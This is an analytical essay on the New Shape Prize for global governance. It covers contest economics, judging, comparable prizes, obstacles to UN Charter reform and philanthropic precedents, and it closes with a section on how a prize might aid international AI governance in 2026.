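When *n* entrants compete for a prize worth *V*, their total spending is *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Two entrants together spend half the value of the prize, ten spend 90 per cent, and thousands spend almost all of it. With a $5 million prize and 2,702 entrants, each spends about $1,850 and has an expected profit of 68 cents.

The formula also shows what a sponsor gives up by attracting a crowd:

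| Entrants | Spending by each | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $450,000 | $4.5 million |
| 100 | $49,500 | $4.95 million |
| 2,702 | $1,850 | $5.0 million |

Rethink Priorities reports the same trade-off in research on contests, where a smaller field makes each entrant work harder but lowers the chance of finding an exceptional solution. For a puzzle that a single insight might solve, 2,702 small efforts could easily be better than ten large ones. But a plan for a world institution needs legal drafting, budgets and some idea of what governments would accept, and $1,850 pays for perhaps a week of professional work.

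The model assumes that entrants are equally able, know the prize and the number of rivals, care only about money and don't mind risk. The real contest broke most of these assumptions:

- Entrants didn't know how many others would enter. If each had expected a field of 500, each would have spent $9,980, and all 2,702 together would have spent almost $27 million.
- The foundation paid out only $1.8 million, which in the model justifies about $670 of work each.
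- Some had a head start. Lopez-Claros and his colleagues could build on a published plan for a new Charter, while Fisher wrote his entry in a rush.
- People overrate their own chances. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) adds a factor λ by which entrants overestimate the effect of their work. In the simplest case each then spends *V*λ(*n* − 1)/(*n* − 1 + λ)². If everyone thought their work was twice as effective as it was (λ = 2), each would spend about $3,700, and the total would be twice the prize fund.

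As further evidence, *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites a series of laboratory experiments in which contestants often spent more than the model predicts. But *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that total spending can be below the value of the prizes as well as above it when a large contest has many winners and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

Entrants also had reasons to compete besides the money. For the Ansari XPRIZE, the model predicts that the 26 teams would spend about $370,000 each, or $9.6 million in total, less than a tenth of what they invested. The teams presumably hoped for a business or fame, or just wanted to build a spacecraft. Many New Shape entrants must have wanted to be heard, so they may well have put in more than $5 million worth of work.

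Economists first used the model to study lobbying, where the money competitors spend trying to win is mostly wasted. The sponsor of a prize is paying for the entrants' effort, but that effort still has to be useful to somebody. The foundation left 98 per cent of the entries out of its library, so the public can't read them.

### How judges treat unfamiliar ideas

A brilliant entry helps only if the judges recognise it. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how well experts recognise good proposals with an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They collected 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10, producing 2,130 scores. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring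 them.

Evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own field, probably because specialists noticed more faults. The closest evaluators gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones. Highly novel proposals also scored lower, although a little novelty helped. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were worse on average.

The scores were also very noisy, with differences between the proposals explaining only 26 per cent of the variation. If the scores of New Shape's readers were equally noisy, one reader's score would have been a poor measure of an entry's merit. Averaging would have helped. In an average of *k* independent scores, differences between the proposals explain a share of roughly 0.26*k*/(1 + 0.26(*k* − 1)) of the variation, which is 41 per cent for two readers and 83 per cent for 14. But 14 full readings of every entry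 would have taken about 23,000 hours, and averaging would not remove a bias that all the readers shared.

A large number of entries can push judges towards familiar ideas. In *Distant search, narrow attention*, Piezunka and Dahlander (2015) studied how 922 organisations handled 105,127 suggestions from outsiders. The organisations were less likely to pay attention to suggestions far from what they knew, especially as suggestions piled up. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, Piezunka compares this to coming back from holiday to a full inbox and answering the easy messages first. He recommends aiming for 100 ideas from a very diverse group instead of 10,000 from anyone.

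The comparison with New Shape isn't exact, because some of those organisations were under pressure to act on a fixed share of suggestions, which favours easy ones, whereas the New Shape panels only had to rank proposals. The final result is weak evidence of a similar preference for easy proposals. UN reform plans made up three of the 14 finalists and two of the three winners, but a random draw would pick at least two of those three plans about 9 per cent of the time.

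### A euro exit and a chicken breast

The Wolfson Economics Prize is probably the closest comparison with New Shape, because it also rewarded a written plan for changing an international institution. Simon Wolfson, who ran the British clothing retailer Next, offered £250,000 through a family trust for the best plan for managing a country's exit from the euro. The judges chose the economist Roger Bootle and his team at Capital Economics from 425 entries, according to the Washington Examiner's *London team wins prize for study of euro exit* (2012). Euromoney's *Nomura’s Nordvig shortlisted for Wolfson prize* reports that each shortlisted entry received £10,000.

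Under Bootle's plan, a government leaving the euro would announce its departure only three days ahead, preferably on a Friday. It would convert wages, prices and loans into a new currency at one to one and let that currency fall. It would also convert its own debt and try to renegotiate it, perhaps defaulting on a large part. Judges could check whether these practical steps were consistent and compare them with earlier break-ups, such as the division of Czechoslovakia's currency in 1993. One government could also carry out most of the steps without the consent of others, whereas no government could adopt a new UN Charter alone.

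In City A.M.'s *Bootle’s team wins £250,000 for Grexit plan*, Bootle called the scheme "detailed and thorough, but not novel". This suggests a more modest use for an ideas contest, getting capable people to work out a known idea in detail. Lopez-Claros and colleagues did much the same with an old plan for the UN. Wolfson wanted a plan ready in case the euro broke up, and a contingency plan can be worth paying for even if nobody uses it. Greece, the country most people had in mind, kept the euro, so nobody found out whether Bootle's plan would have worked.

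Prizes that use physical tests can also end in disputes. In December 2020 XPRIZE launched Feed the Next Billion, a $15 million competition for alternatives to chicken breasts and fish fillets. Six finalists brought their products to Abu Dhabi in July 2024, but none won a grand prize. AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand prize* reports that four finalists objected publicly. They said they had passed every pass-or-fail test, after which the rules promised prizes to the three highest scorers. Kantha Shelke, a judge, replied that no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant answered that the published guidelines contained no minimum.

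The criteria also conflicted. Shelke pointed out that more salt could make a product taste better but less nutritious. New Shape's judges had similar trouble weighing fast decisions against accountability. XPRIZE had also changed the rules partway through to give the main sponsor a 90-day right of first refusal over investment and licensing deals, and several of the better-known companies left. XPRIZE (2024) said that the teams had come close, that it had paid out $3 million at the semi-final stage, and that the judges had sole discretion over whether to declare a winner.

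| | Ansari XPRIZE | Wolfson Prize | Feed the Next Billion | New Shape Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money offered | $10 million | £250,000 for the winner | $15 million | $5 million |
| What decided it | Flights against fixed requirements | Opinions of a written plan | Product tests and a disputed scorecard | Opinions of written plans |
| Money paid | $10 million | £250,000, and £10,000 per shortlisted entry | $3 million | $1.8 million |

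A sponsor that gets no good entries can also wait. Challenge Works' *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026) describes how the company kept its £8 million Longitude Prize open for almost ten years, until a team produced a device that could distinguish a bacterial infection from a viral one in under an hour. The Global Challenges Foundation couldn't have waited in the same way, because it had no threshold for deciding when to stop.

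### Two critics

Evanoff argues that even first-rate judges will make mistakes about unfamiliar, untested ideas, so essay contests can reward the wrong people. The hundredfold errors in Samarasinghe's winning entry support this argument, and recognizing them as errors doesn't depend on taste.

Evanoff also thinks sponsors should be held responsible for the harm their contests cause. He mentions the early aviators who died chasing prizes, and he thinks the foundation should consider the political fallout if its competition did reorder the world. He recommends wide consultation and oversight committees drawn from several interest groups. These might make a contest fairer, but they would be no better than a jury at testing a design for a General Assembly.

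Anthony Judge, who started the *Encyclopedia of World Problems and Human Potential*, published a broader critique a month after the launch. In *Global Challenge of the Global Challenge* (2016), an essay on the website Laetus in Praesens, he asked how the organisers could properly assess 100, 1,000 or 10,000 entries. He doubted that people could break with old patterns while meeting criteria set in advance. He also objected to the search for a single framework, and thought reformers kept starting over without asking why earlier plans had failed.

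He was right to worry about numbers. His complaint about past failures also holds up fairly well, since the entry format had no section on why earlier UN reforms had stalled. His point about a single framework mattered less, because the jury chose three very different plans and the foundation later gave up on the idea of one solution.

Judge's most useful suggestion was to map the entries against one another with text-analysis software, so that the losing ones would not become "lost knowledge". The foundation instead sorted its published shortlist into eight loose categories. A map of all 2,702 could have shown which ideas people in different countries had reached independently, and where they disagreed. Language models would now make this cheap. (Some of his other suggestions, such as arranging proposals on polyhedra or turning strategies into music, are harder to imagine a jury using.)

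He also recommended simulation, which partly answers Evanoff. Nobody can test a world institution in advance, but judges can test parts of a design. An accountant can check the budget, and a lawyer can list the steps that need a Charter amendment. Former diplomats could play the governments in an invented crisis and try to block a decision under each finalist's voting rules. A design could pass these tests and still fail in practice, but the judges would at least identify designs that don't work even in theory.

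### Networks and attention

A contest can do some good even if the judges pick the wrong winner, because it introduces people to each other. The best evidence comes from a 2005 race for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Rethink Priorities reports that Sigurdson (2021) used data on more than 1,600 people to compare scientists who took part with similar ones who did not. Over the next ten years, the participants had 31 per cent more distinct co-authors a year and were more likely to work with people from other disciplines. Challenge Works notes that Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team, later led Google's driverless car project.

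New Shape had a similar effect on a smaller scale, since both the Global Governance Forum and Together First came out of its meetings and working groups. Although Whitfield complained about the list of risks, he praised the foundation for starting to bring together a global community in Stockholm. But DARPA's teams had to build a vehicle, while most New Shape entrants only had to submit a text, which they could write alone.

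Prizes can also draw attention to a subject. Rethink Priorities' review describes a study of 405 scientific prizes by Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), which found that topics attracted 40 per cent more publications and 37 per cent more new researchers after work on them won a prize. These prizes honoured finished work, though, so other scientists already had results to build on. Another study in the review found that researchers working close to a prizewinner tended to lose attention.

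The people who read the entries may benefit too. *Crowding-Out or Crowding-In?*, a study of a multinational company's suggestion system, found that employees were about three times as likely to propose an idea of their own on days when they evaluated other people's. The ideas they had in the following two weeks were 19 per cent more valuable than their usual ones, though no more novel. New Shape's regional panels read far more proposals than the final jury did, so they may have learned the most from the competition. The foundation doesn't seem to have asked them for ideas.

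An essay contest can have a long influence through its readers. The Berggruen Institute offers $50,000 each for philosophical essays in English and Chinese. It models its contest on the Académie de Dijon's, for which Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote his first *Discourse* in 1750. The essay made Rousseau famous, and people still read it. It needed only readers to have an effect, but a plan for a new Security Council also needs governments to adopt it.

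## What blocks reform of international institutions, and where has private money helped?

Governments can give the UN substantially new powers only by amending its founding treaty, the Charter. The United Nations' *Chapter XVIII* contains the amendment rules in two short articles.

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, two-thirds of all members, or 129 of 193, must vote for an amendment in the General Assembly. The same number must then ratify it under their own constitutions, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Because the threshold is based on all members, abstaining or missing the vote has the same effect as voting no.

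Any one of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can therefore block an amendment by doing nothing, and any 65 other members can do the same together. The 65 smallest members have about one per cent of the world's population.

The review conference that the Article 109 Coalition wants would be easier to call. It would need 129 votes in the Assembly and nine in the Security Council, where the ten elected members could supply all nine without any of the permanent five. But any amendments the conference recommended would face the same ratification rule as other amendments.

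### The amendments that passed

Members have amended the Charter in only three rounds, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*:

| Adopted | In force | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 1963 | August 1965 | Security Council enlarged from 11 members to 15, with nine votes needed for a decision instead of seven; Economic and Social Council enlarged from 18 to 27 |
| December 1965 | June 1968 | Nine Security Council votes needed to call a review conference, instead of seven |
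| December 1971 | September 1973 | Economic and Social Council enlarged from 27 to 54 |

All of these amendments changed the size of a council or the number of votes it needed, and none gave the UN a new power. Members have not amended the Charter since 1973.

If each permanent member were as likely as not to ratify an amendment, and each decided independently, all five would do so only one time in 32. The history of the first amendment suggests that they don't decide independently. Sharei (2026), in *Reviving Article 109*, an article that argues for a review conference, points out that China was the only one of the five to vote for the larger Security Council. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and the United States and Britain abstained. Yet all five ratified it within 20 months, and the US Senate approved it by 71 votes to none. (Sharei writes that every member ratified, but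 the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* lists 107 parties, a few short of the membership at the time.)

UN membership had more than doubled since 1945, and the new members wanted seats. A permanent member that refused to ratify would have opposed them almost alone. The amendment also took little from the five permanent members, who kept their seats and vetoes. Their main loss was that a resolution all five supported now needed votes from four other members to pass, up from two. Lopez-Claros and his colleagues, by contrast, proposed abolishing the veto and taking away three of the five permanent seats.

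The veto isn't the only obstacle, since governments also agreed to hold a conference to review the Charter and never held it. The Charter put the question on the Assembly's agenda for 1955, and that year both the Assembly and the Security Council agreed to hold the conference "at an appropriate time". The Soviet Union voted against it in the Council but could not block it. A committee open to every member then failed for twelve years to agree on a date. In 1967, Sharei writes, the Assembly kept the committee going but gave it no further deadline.

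### Are good designs scarce?

The fate of the Commission on Global Governance is evidence against the New Shape Prize's assumption that the world lacked good designs for its institutions. This international group, led by Ingvar Carlsson, then Sweden's prime minister, and Shridath Ramphal, a former head of the Commonwealth, published a 410-page report in January 1995, in time for the UN's fiftieth anniversary. SUNS (1995), a development news service, reported that the Commission wanted the UN Security Council's permanent members to start by refraining from using the veto. The Commission also wanted a new economic council, more representative than the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. According to University of Earth's *Governance*, an overview of strategies for world problems, it hoped that a world conference in 1998 would give form to its proposals.

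Governments never held that conference either. *The Millennium Year and the Reform Process*, which members of the Commission on Global Governance wrote for the UN's summit in 2000, reported that long discussions in the Assembly's working groups had produced "meagre agreement", that the Security Council was unchanged, and that their call for democratic oversight of the world economy had gone unheeded.

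They did see progress on landmines and on the International Criminal Court. In both cases, willing governments wrote a new treaty, which did not require amending the Charter, and went ahead without the United States, Russia or China. The Commission also scaled back its immediate goal. It still wanted an economic council, but proposed starting with informal talks between the G8 group of large economies and an equal number of developing countries. In December 1999, finance ministers started something very similar, the G20, which no country had to ratify. National leaders began to attend during the financial crisis of 2008.

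Governments can find plenty of general proposals for reform, but far fewer that are detailed enough to start carrying out right away. Germany's development ministry has added to their sources by funding the United Nations University's *Global Governance Innovation Platform*, which offers UN members case studies and data for designing new institutions and reforming old ones. *Multilateralism Needs a New Deal, Can Anyone Deliver it?* (Kozul-Wright, 2026) looks back on more than 30 years at the UN, much of it spent under one "largely futile" reform effort or another. Despite this scepticism, Kozul-Wright complains that no candidate for secretary-general has presented a strategy with goals, timelines and costs.

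### When a crisis opens the way

The best argument for preparing designs in advance is that political will can appear suddenly. The economist Milton Friedman thought that only a crisis produces real change, and that people's response then depends on the ideas already available. Lopez-Claros gives the same reason for finishing a draft Charter now.

The treaties that followed the Chernobyl disaster support this argument. They came out of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear power and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces the preparation back to 1959, when the agency first planned how to help members after a radiation accident. An expert committee later drafted model agreements for mutual assistance, which the agency circulated in 1967. The agency issued guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and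 on reporting radioactive releases that cross borders in 1985, but governments could ignore all of these measures.

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. In May, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency decided to call in government experts. Experts from 62 countries drafted two treaties in under five weeks, finishing by mid-August, and the agency's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One treaty requires a government to warn others of an accident that could affect them, and it took effect a month later. The other sets out how governments ask for and offer help, and it took effect in February 1987.

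The earlier guidelines clearly influenced the treaties. The IAEA's published record of the negotiations includes the guidelines alongside the working drafts, and the assistance treaty's preamble refers to the agency's work on them. But the treaties demanded little of governments. They contain no penalties, and reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons is voluntary. The guidelines had also come from the agency that would host the negotiations, so the relevant officials already knew them, an advantage that a winning entry in a foundation's online library doesn't have.

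Ideas and political will therefore complement each other. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a crisis opens the way to a reform in the next ten years. Suppose also that governments would then have a 30 per cent chance of adopting the reform if a detailed design were ready, and a 10 per cent chance if none were. Preparing the design would raise the chance of reform by 4 percentage points (0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.04), which could easily justify spending a few million dollars when the risk is a global catastrophe.

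If a permanent member would refuse even in a crisis, *p* and *q* are both zero and the design adds nothing. It also adds little if officials could write an equally good treaty from scratch in a few weeks, because *p* and *q* would be almost the same. Private donors can try to raise *p* by paying for designs, as the foundation did. They can also pay for staff and services, or offer governments a reason to act, and each has an important precedent.

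### Edward Bok's prize for peace

In July 1923 Edward Bok, a retired magazine editor, offered $100,000 (close to $2 million in today's money) for the best practical plan for the United States to work with other nations to keep the peace. The US Senate had refused to let the country join the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, and Bok wanted a way around the deadlock. According to TIME's *The Bok Peace*, the president of Harvard expected the contest to produce new ideas, while the head of the Carnegie Foundation doubted it would produce anything feasible beyond an association for education.

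Bok received 22,165 plans (The Michigan Daily, 1924), about eight times as many as the New Shape Prize did. The winner was Charles Levermore, a 68-year-old former college president. Under his plan's main proposals, the United States would immediately join the Permanent Court of International Justice, known as the World Court. It would also take part in the League's work without becoming a member, on condition that the League relied on moral pressure instead of military and economic force.

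According to TIME, Bok gave the winner $50,000 when the jury chose the plan. The winner would get the other $50,000 only if the Senate approved the plan in substance or the jury decided that it had enough popular support. To measure that support, the organisers held an unofficial national referendum through newspapers, magazines and other organisations. They expected about as many votes as in a presidential election.

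Of the 610,558 votes received, TIME put the share in favour at 87.5 per cent, or 534,177. But the country had 25 to 30 million active voters, so only about 2 per cent of them had endorsed the plan. The jury decided this was too few. The Senate never seriously took up the plan, and Levermore did not get the second $50,000.

Several senators objected to the contest itself. The Evening Post's *Examined by Senate* (1924) reported an inquiry into charges that organised propaganda supported the plan and that foreigners were trying to influence American policy. Bok testified that he had paid for everything himself but, according to *World Peace*, a newspaper report of the hearing, refused to say how much had been spent on advertising. The Eleanor Roosevelt Papers Project's *Esther Lape (1881-1981)*, a biography of the woman who ran the contest, records that the Senate suspended its hearings when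 former president Woodrow Wilson died and never resumed them.

According to TIME's *National Affairs*, losing entrants also complained, claiming that Bok had packed the jury with League supporters and that 22 young women had read and discarded most of the plans. If that number is right, each of them had about 1,000 plans to read. New Shape's regional panels must have faced a similar problem.

After the contest, Lape published twenty of the plans with an analysis, and the award's organisers campaigned for US membership of the World Court. They did so through the American Foundation, whose records in the Swarthmore College Peace Collection (*American Foundation Collected Records*) run until 1937. The Senate voted to join the court in 1926, but with conditions that its existing members would not fully accept. A second attempt in 1935 won 52 votes to 36, seven short of the required two-thirds.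 The Second World War changed far more minds than the contest had, and the United States joined the court's successor in 1945.

To his credit, Bok decided in advance what would count as political success, which the Global Challenges Foundation never did. But the incentive was misplaced because the extra $50,000 gave Levermore, who had no power over the Senate, a reason to want its approval, while a senator who supported the plan gained nothing. Other donors ran contests at about the same time without trying to solve this problem. Raphael Herman, a Detroit manufacturer, held one that involved no legislation, offering $25,000 for an educational plan to promote peace. TIME reported that it drew more than 5,000 entries.

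### Rockefeller money for the League's health work

In 1922 the Rockefeller Foundation, created in 1913 with an American oil fortune, began giving money to the League of Nations' new health organisation. The League had little to spend on health, and the United States, as a non-member, contributed nothing officially. Washington also opposed a plan to merge an older international health office in Paris into the League, so that office continued alongside the League's health organisation. The foundation's grants let American money reach the League even though domestic politics kept the US government out.

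The foundation paid mainly for study tours, in which several hundred public health officials worked alongside their counterparts in other countries, and for a system for collecting and sharing news of epidemics. In 1925 the League opened a bureau in Singapore, where staff gathered reports of plague, cholera and smallpox from Asian ports and sent out regular summaries by telegraph and radio. Historians commonly estimate that Rockefeller grants covered about a third of the health organisation's budget, and more in some years.

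Governments still had to cooperate, though none had to amend a treaty or give up a veto. The League had to accept the gifts, national health services had to release staff for the tours, and port authorities had to report cases. A port that reported plague might lose trade, since other ports could quarantine its ships. But sending a telegram cost almost nothing, and a port that took part learned which arriving ships were dangerous. In terms of the ten-country example, *c* was low and each government gained something of its own from the exchange.

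The Singapore bureau took about three years to set up after the first grants. It stopped work there when Japanese forces took the city in 1942, but its methods survived. After the Second World War, the World Health Organization (WHO) took over the League's work on epidemics and medical standards. WHO was still publishing the League's weekly bulletin of disease reports, launched in 1926, in the 2020s. Governments had been negotiating over epidemics since 1851, so they would probably have built a similar system eventually. The grants most likely brought it forward by years and gave WHO trained people and working procedures to start with.

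### Warren Buffett's conditional pledge

Most nuclear reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which isn't enriched enough for a bomb, but the equipment that makes it can also make uranium for weapons. Governments had therefore discussed an international fuel reserve for decades. A country that knew it could buy fuel even if a supplier cut it off for political reasons would have less reason to build its own enrichment plant.

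The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American charity that works to reduce nuclear dangers, offered to help pay for a reserve of low-enriched uranium. Its co-chairman, the former senator Sam Nunn, persuaded the investor Warren Buffett to put up $50 million and announced the offer in Vienna on 19 September 2006. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017), governments had to contribute another $100 million and the IAEA had to approve the reserve, both within two years. Nunn had suggested that governments match the money one to one, but Buffett insisted on two to one so that they would do more than express support.

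This was a conditional pledge, a promise of money if governments or others first take a stated step. The pledges came in over two and a half years:

| Donor | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United States | $49.54 million |
| European Union | Up to €24.4 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million |
| Kuwait | $10 million |
| Norway | $5 million |

The euro pledge was worth roughly $32 million, so governments had promised about $96 million before Kuwait joined in March 2009. Kuwait's $10 million took the total past Buffett's funding threshold. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Warren E. Buffett* put the combined total at about $157 million, which agrees with these figures.

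Getting approval was harder than raising the money. Some states feared that the reserve would become an excuse to deny them the right to enrich uranium, and worried about a private group intruding on the business of governments. The agency's staff assured members that they would not have to give up enrichment to use the reserve. Buffett extended the deadline three times, by a year each time. On 3 December 2010 the agency's 35-member board approved the reserve by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions and one absence.

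Kazakhstan was the only country that offered to host it. The agency and the Kazakh government signed an agreement in 2015, and Russia and China agreed to let the uranium cross their territory. The building opened in August 2017, almost eleven years after the pledge, and the fuel arrived in 2019.

Buffett's condition worked partly because a half-funded fuel bank would have been useless. When the fund was just short of its target, Kuwait could secure the whole bank and release Buffett's $50 million by giving only $10 million. Each emissions cut, by contrast, does a little good, and no single cut completes the job. In the ten-country example, a donor would have to offer each government more than $3 billion to make cutting worthwhile, or over $30 billion in all. Few philanthropists could afford that once, let alone for the whole world's emissions. A conditional pledge therefore suits a shared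 facility with a fixed price much better than a redesign of the Security Council.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International IAEA LEU Bank* credits the pledge with helping to end years of stagnation. The dates fit, but NTI is judging its own project, and Russia set up a similar reserve at Angarsk by the end of 2010 without a philanthropist's help. It is also unclear whether the bank has stopped any country from enriching uranium. The United Arab Emirates has ruled out enrichment, but it made that choice before the bank existed. No country appears to have drawn fuel from the bank, which isn't necessarily a failure, since a reserve can reassure people without being used, but the benefit is hard to measure as a result.

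### How the New Shape Prize compares

| | Bok, 1923 | Rockefeller, from 1922 | Buffett, 2006 | New Shape, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $100,000 offered, $50,000 paid | About a third of a health budget | $50 million, with $100 million required from governments | $5 million offered, $1.8 million paid |
| What it bought | 22,165 plans and a referendum | Disease reports and staff exchanges | Part of a uranium reserve | 2,702 proposals and three awards |
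| Governments that had to act | The US Senate, for the second payment | The League's members and port authorities | Donor states, the IAEA's board, Kazakhstan, Russia and China | None for the awards; up to 129 to adopt a plan |
| Time taken | Six months to choose a winner | About three years to the Singapore bureau | Four years to approval, 13 to delivery | 18 months to the awards |
| What lasted | A campaign for the World Court | Methods and services that WHO took over | A stocked fuel bank | A draft Charter, a library and new organisations |

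The two contests produced results quickly because no government had to act first. The other two projects, backed by Rockefeller and Buffett, took longer but left working services behind. A plausible reason is that both donors worked through an existing institution that could accept the money under its current rules, and chose tasks that most governments already had some interest in. Four cases can't establish a rule, especially as people remember successful grants and pledges better than failed ones.

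It would be unfair to say the Global Challenges Foundation should simply have copied them, because it wanted a system that could deal with all the great risks together, and a fuel bank reduces one part of one risk. There may be no cheap, popular step towards such a system.

### Who gave the donors a mandate?

In 1924, Senator Henrik Shipstead of Minnesota thought it foolish to seek world peace with a cash prize. The Senate's inquiry raised a more serious objection, that a rich man was spending undisclosed sums to change the country's foreign policy. Voters cannot elect or remove philanthropists, and this was also true of Szombatfalvy, whose foundation decided which dangers counted, wrote the criteria and approved the payments.

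Kozul-Wright argues more broadly that the "privatization" of international cooperation has left a privileged and unrepresentative few to set priorities and divide up burdens. Funders have begun to discuss the problem themselves. Diplomatic Courier's *Consequential Capital* (2026) describes a September 2026 meeting in New York where the head of the Global Philanthropy Forum framed the discussion around purpose, power, accountability and legitimacy.

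The usual reply is that donors only propose and governments decide. With the fuel bank, for example, NTI left the IAEA to decide where the bank would be, how it would work and who could use it. Two senior NTI staff had passes for the IAEA board's meeting in 2010 but listened to the vote from an empty office elsewhere in the building to avoid seeming to interfere. Similarly, no winning New Shape plan could have taken effect without the consent of the states concerned, and ratification by 129 governments would have given a new Charter a mandate the foundation never had.

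A second reply is that governments neglect some people's interests, especially those of future generations. The political philosopher Rob Reich, a prominent critic of large-scale philanthropy, accepts part of this defence in *Just Giving* (2018), where he argues that foundations can justify their privileges by paying for long-term experiments that officials and companies avoid, as long as the public decides whether to adopt the results.

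Neither reply fully answers the objection, because money affects which proposals governments get to consider. A short-staffed agency will spend more time on an idea that comes with $50 million than on one that comes with no funding. It also matters whether the agency can do without the money. The IAEA could have turned down the fuel bank and carried on as before. The League's health staff would have had much more trouble giving up a third of their budget, and WHO is in a similar position today, with the Gates Foundation among its largest contributors. The objection is therefore stronger against donors who provide something useful for years than against those who run a contest that governments can ignore.

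### The UN in 2026

This problem is likely to grow as governments pay less. The General Assembly approved a regular budget of about $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7 per cent less than the year before. The whole New Shape prize fund would cover about 13 hours of that budget. António Guterres, the outgoing secretary-general, has been cutting and merging parts of the organisation under the UN80 programme. In October, researchers from the United Nations University presented ideas in Geneva for new sources of funding.

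The Security Council is doing less too. Sharei counts 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991, and eight vetoes in 2024, the most in a year since 1986. By May 2026, 118 states had backed a French and Mexican proposal that the permanent members not use their vetoes during mass atrocities. That is only 11 short of the number needed to adopt a Charter amendment, but the proposal is voluntary, and France is the only permanent member to have committed to it. China has launched its own Global Governance Initiative, and proposals for a "Board of Peace" alongside the Council have circulated in Washington. Both could draw governments away from reforming the UN.

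Ponzio, Snyder and Durch (2026), in *Future of International Cooperation Report 2026*, see an opening for reform when a new UN secretary-general takes office on 1 January 2027. But by late November, the latest straw poll was again inconclusive, and no candidate had both regional backing and the support of the Security Council's five permanent members. Kozul-Wright wanted the candidates to publish a plan and an audit of their campaign resources, but none had done so.

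## What could a fixed-sum prize do for the governance of AI?

AI was not among the dangers that the New Shape Prize named in 2016. Ten years later, governments are trying to build institutions to govern it, and a donor with $5 million might reasonably ask whether another prize would help.

### What exists in late 2026

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a discussion forum for AI in August 2025. It later appointed 40 experts to the panel from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The founding resolution, the United Nations' *A/RES/79/325* (2025), limits the panel to non-military uses of AI and requires one main report a year. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can warn governments about a danger but can't tell them what to do.

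The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, released in July 2026, warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. It added that clear evidence of a risk may come too late for anyone to act on it. This is a difficulty for a panel that reports once a year, although it can also publish shorter briefs.

The forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva that same month. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted to base AI governance on human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Delegates said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace. The meeting resulted in an 18-page summary by its co-chairs.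 Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes agreement harder.

On 23 November António Guterres asked UN members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline without a draft text or a budget.

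Smaller groups of governments have moved faster. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks companies for mandatory testing before release. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. By mid-October the number of countries had passed 30, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). But the original list did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

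*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists Britain, France and Japan among the nine governments that signed the Paris Call of 9 November, along with nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. (A news report the next day counted six countries and ten companies.) The companies promised to be able to shut down their models and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". On serious incidents, the signatories only recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the text contains no shared limits on risk, that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

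The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, are talking to each other separately. Axios reported in September that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The talks include the participants that the Paris Call lacks, but no terms have been published. The two countries also start far apart, judging by Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

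There are also plenty of designs for governing AI. The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) counts four competing models from one fortnight in July: the UN's forum, a new China-led body aimed at developing countries, an industry-funded American standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Pax Silica, a US-led alliance that controls access to chips and minerals. Komaitis prefers a network with no central overseer, like the one that runs the internet, where separate organisations set technical standards and coordinate addresses.

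### Which of the missing pieces could a sponsor test?

A sponsor can test some of the missing pieces before any government agrees to use them:

| Missing piece | Possible test | What the test would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Secure channel for incident reports | Send invented reports while hired attackers try to read, alter or trace them | Whether anyone will report a real incident |
| Tool to verify limits on training | Hide prohibited training runs among permitted ones and count how many it finds | Whether countries will let it in |
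| Common method for evaluating models | Have several laboratories examine the same model and compare their results | Whether they all miss the same danger |
| Threshold for convening states | Apply it to past models and see when it would have triggered | Whether it fits future models |
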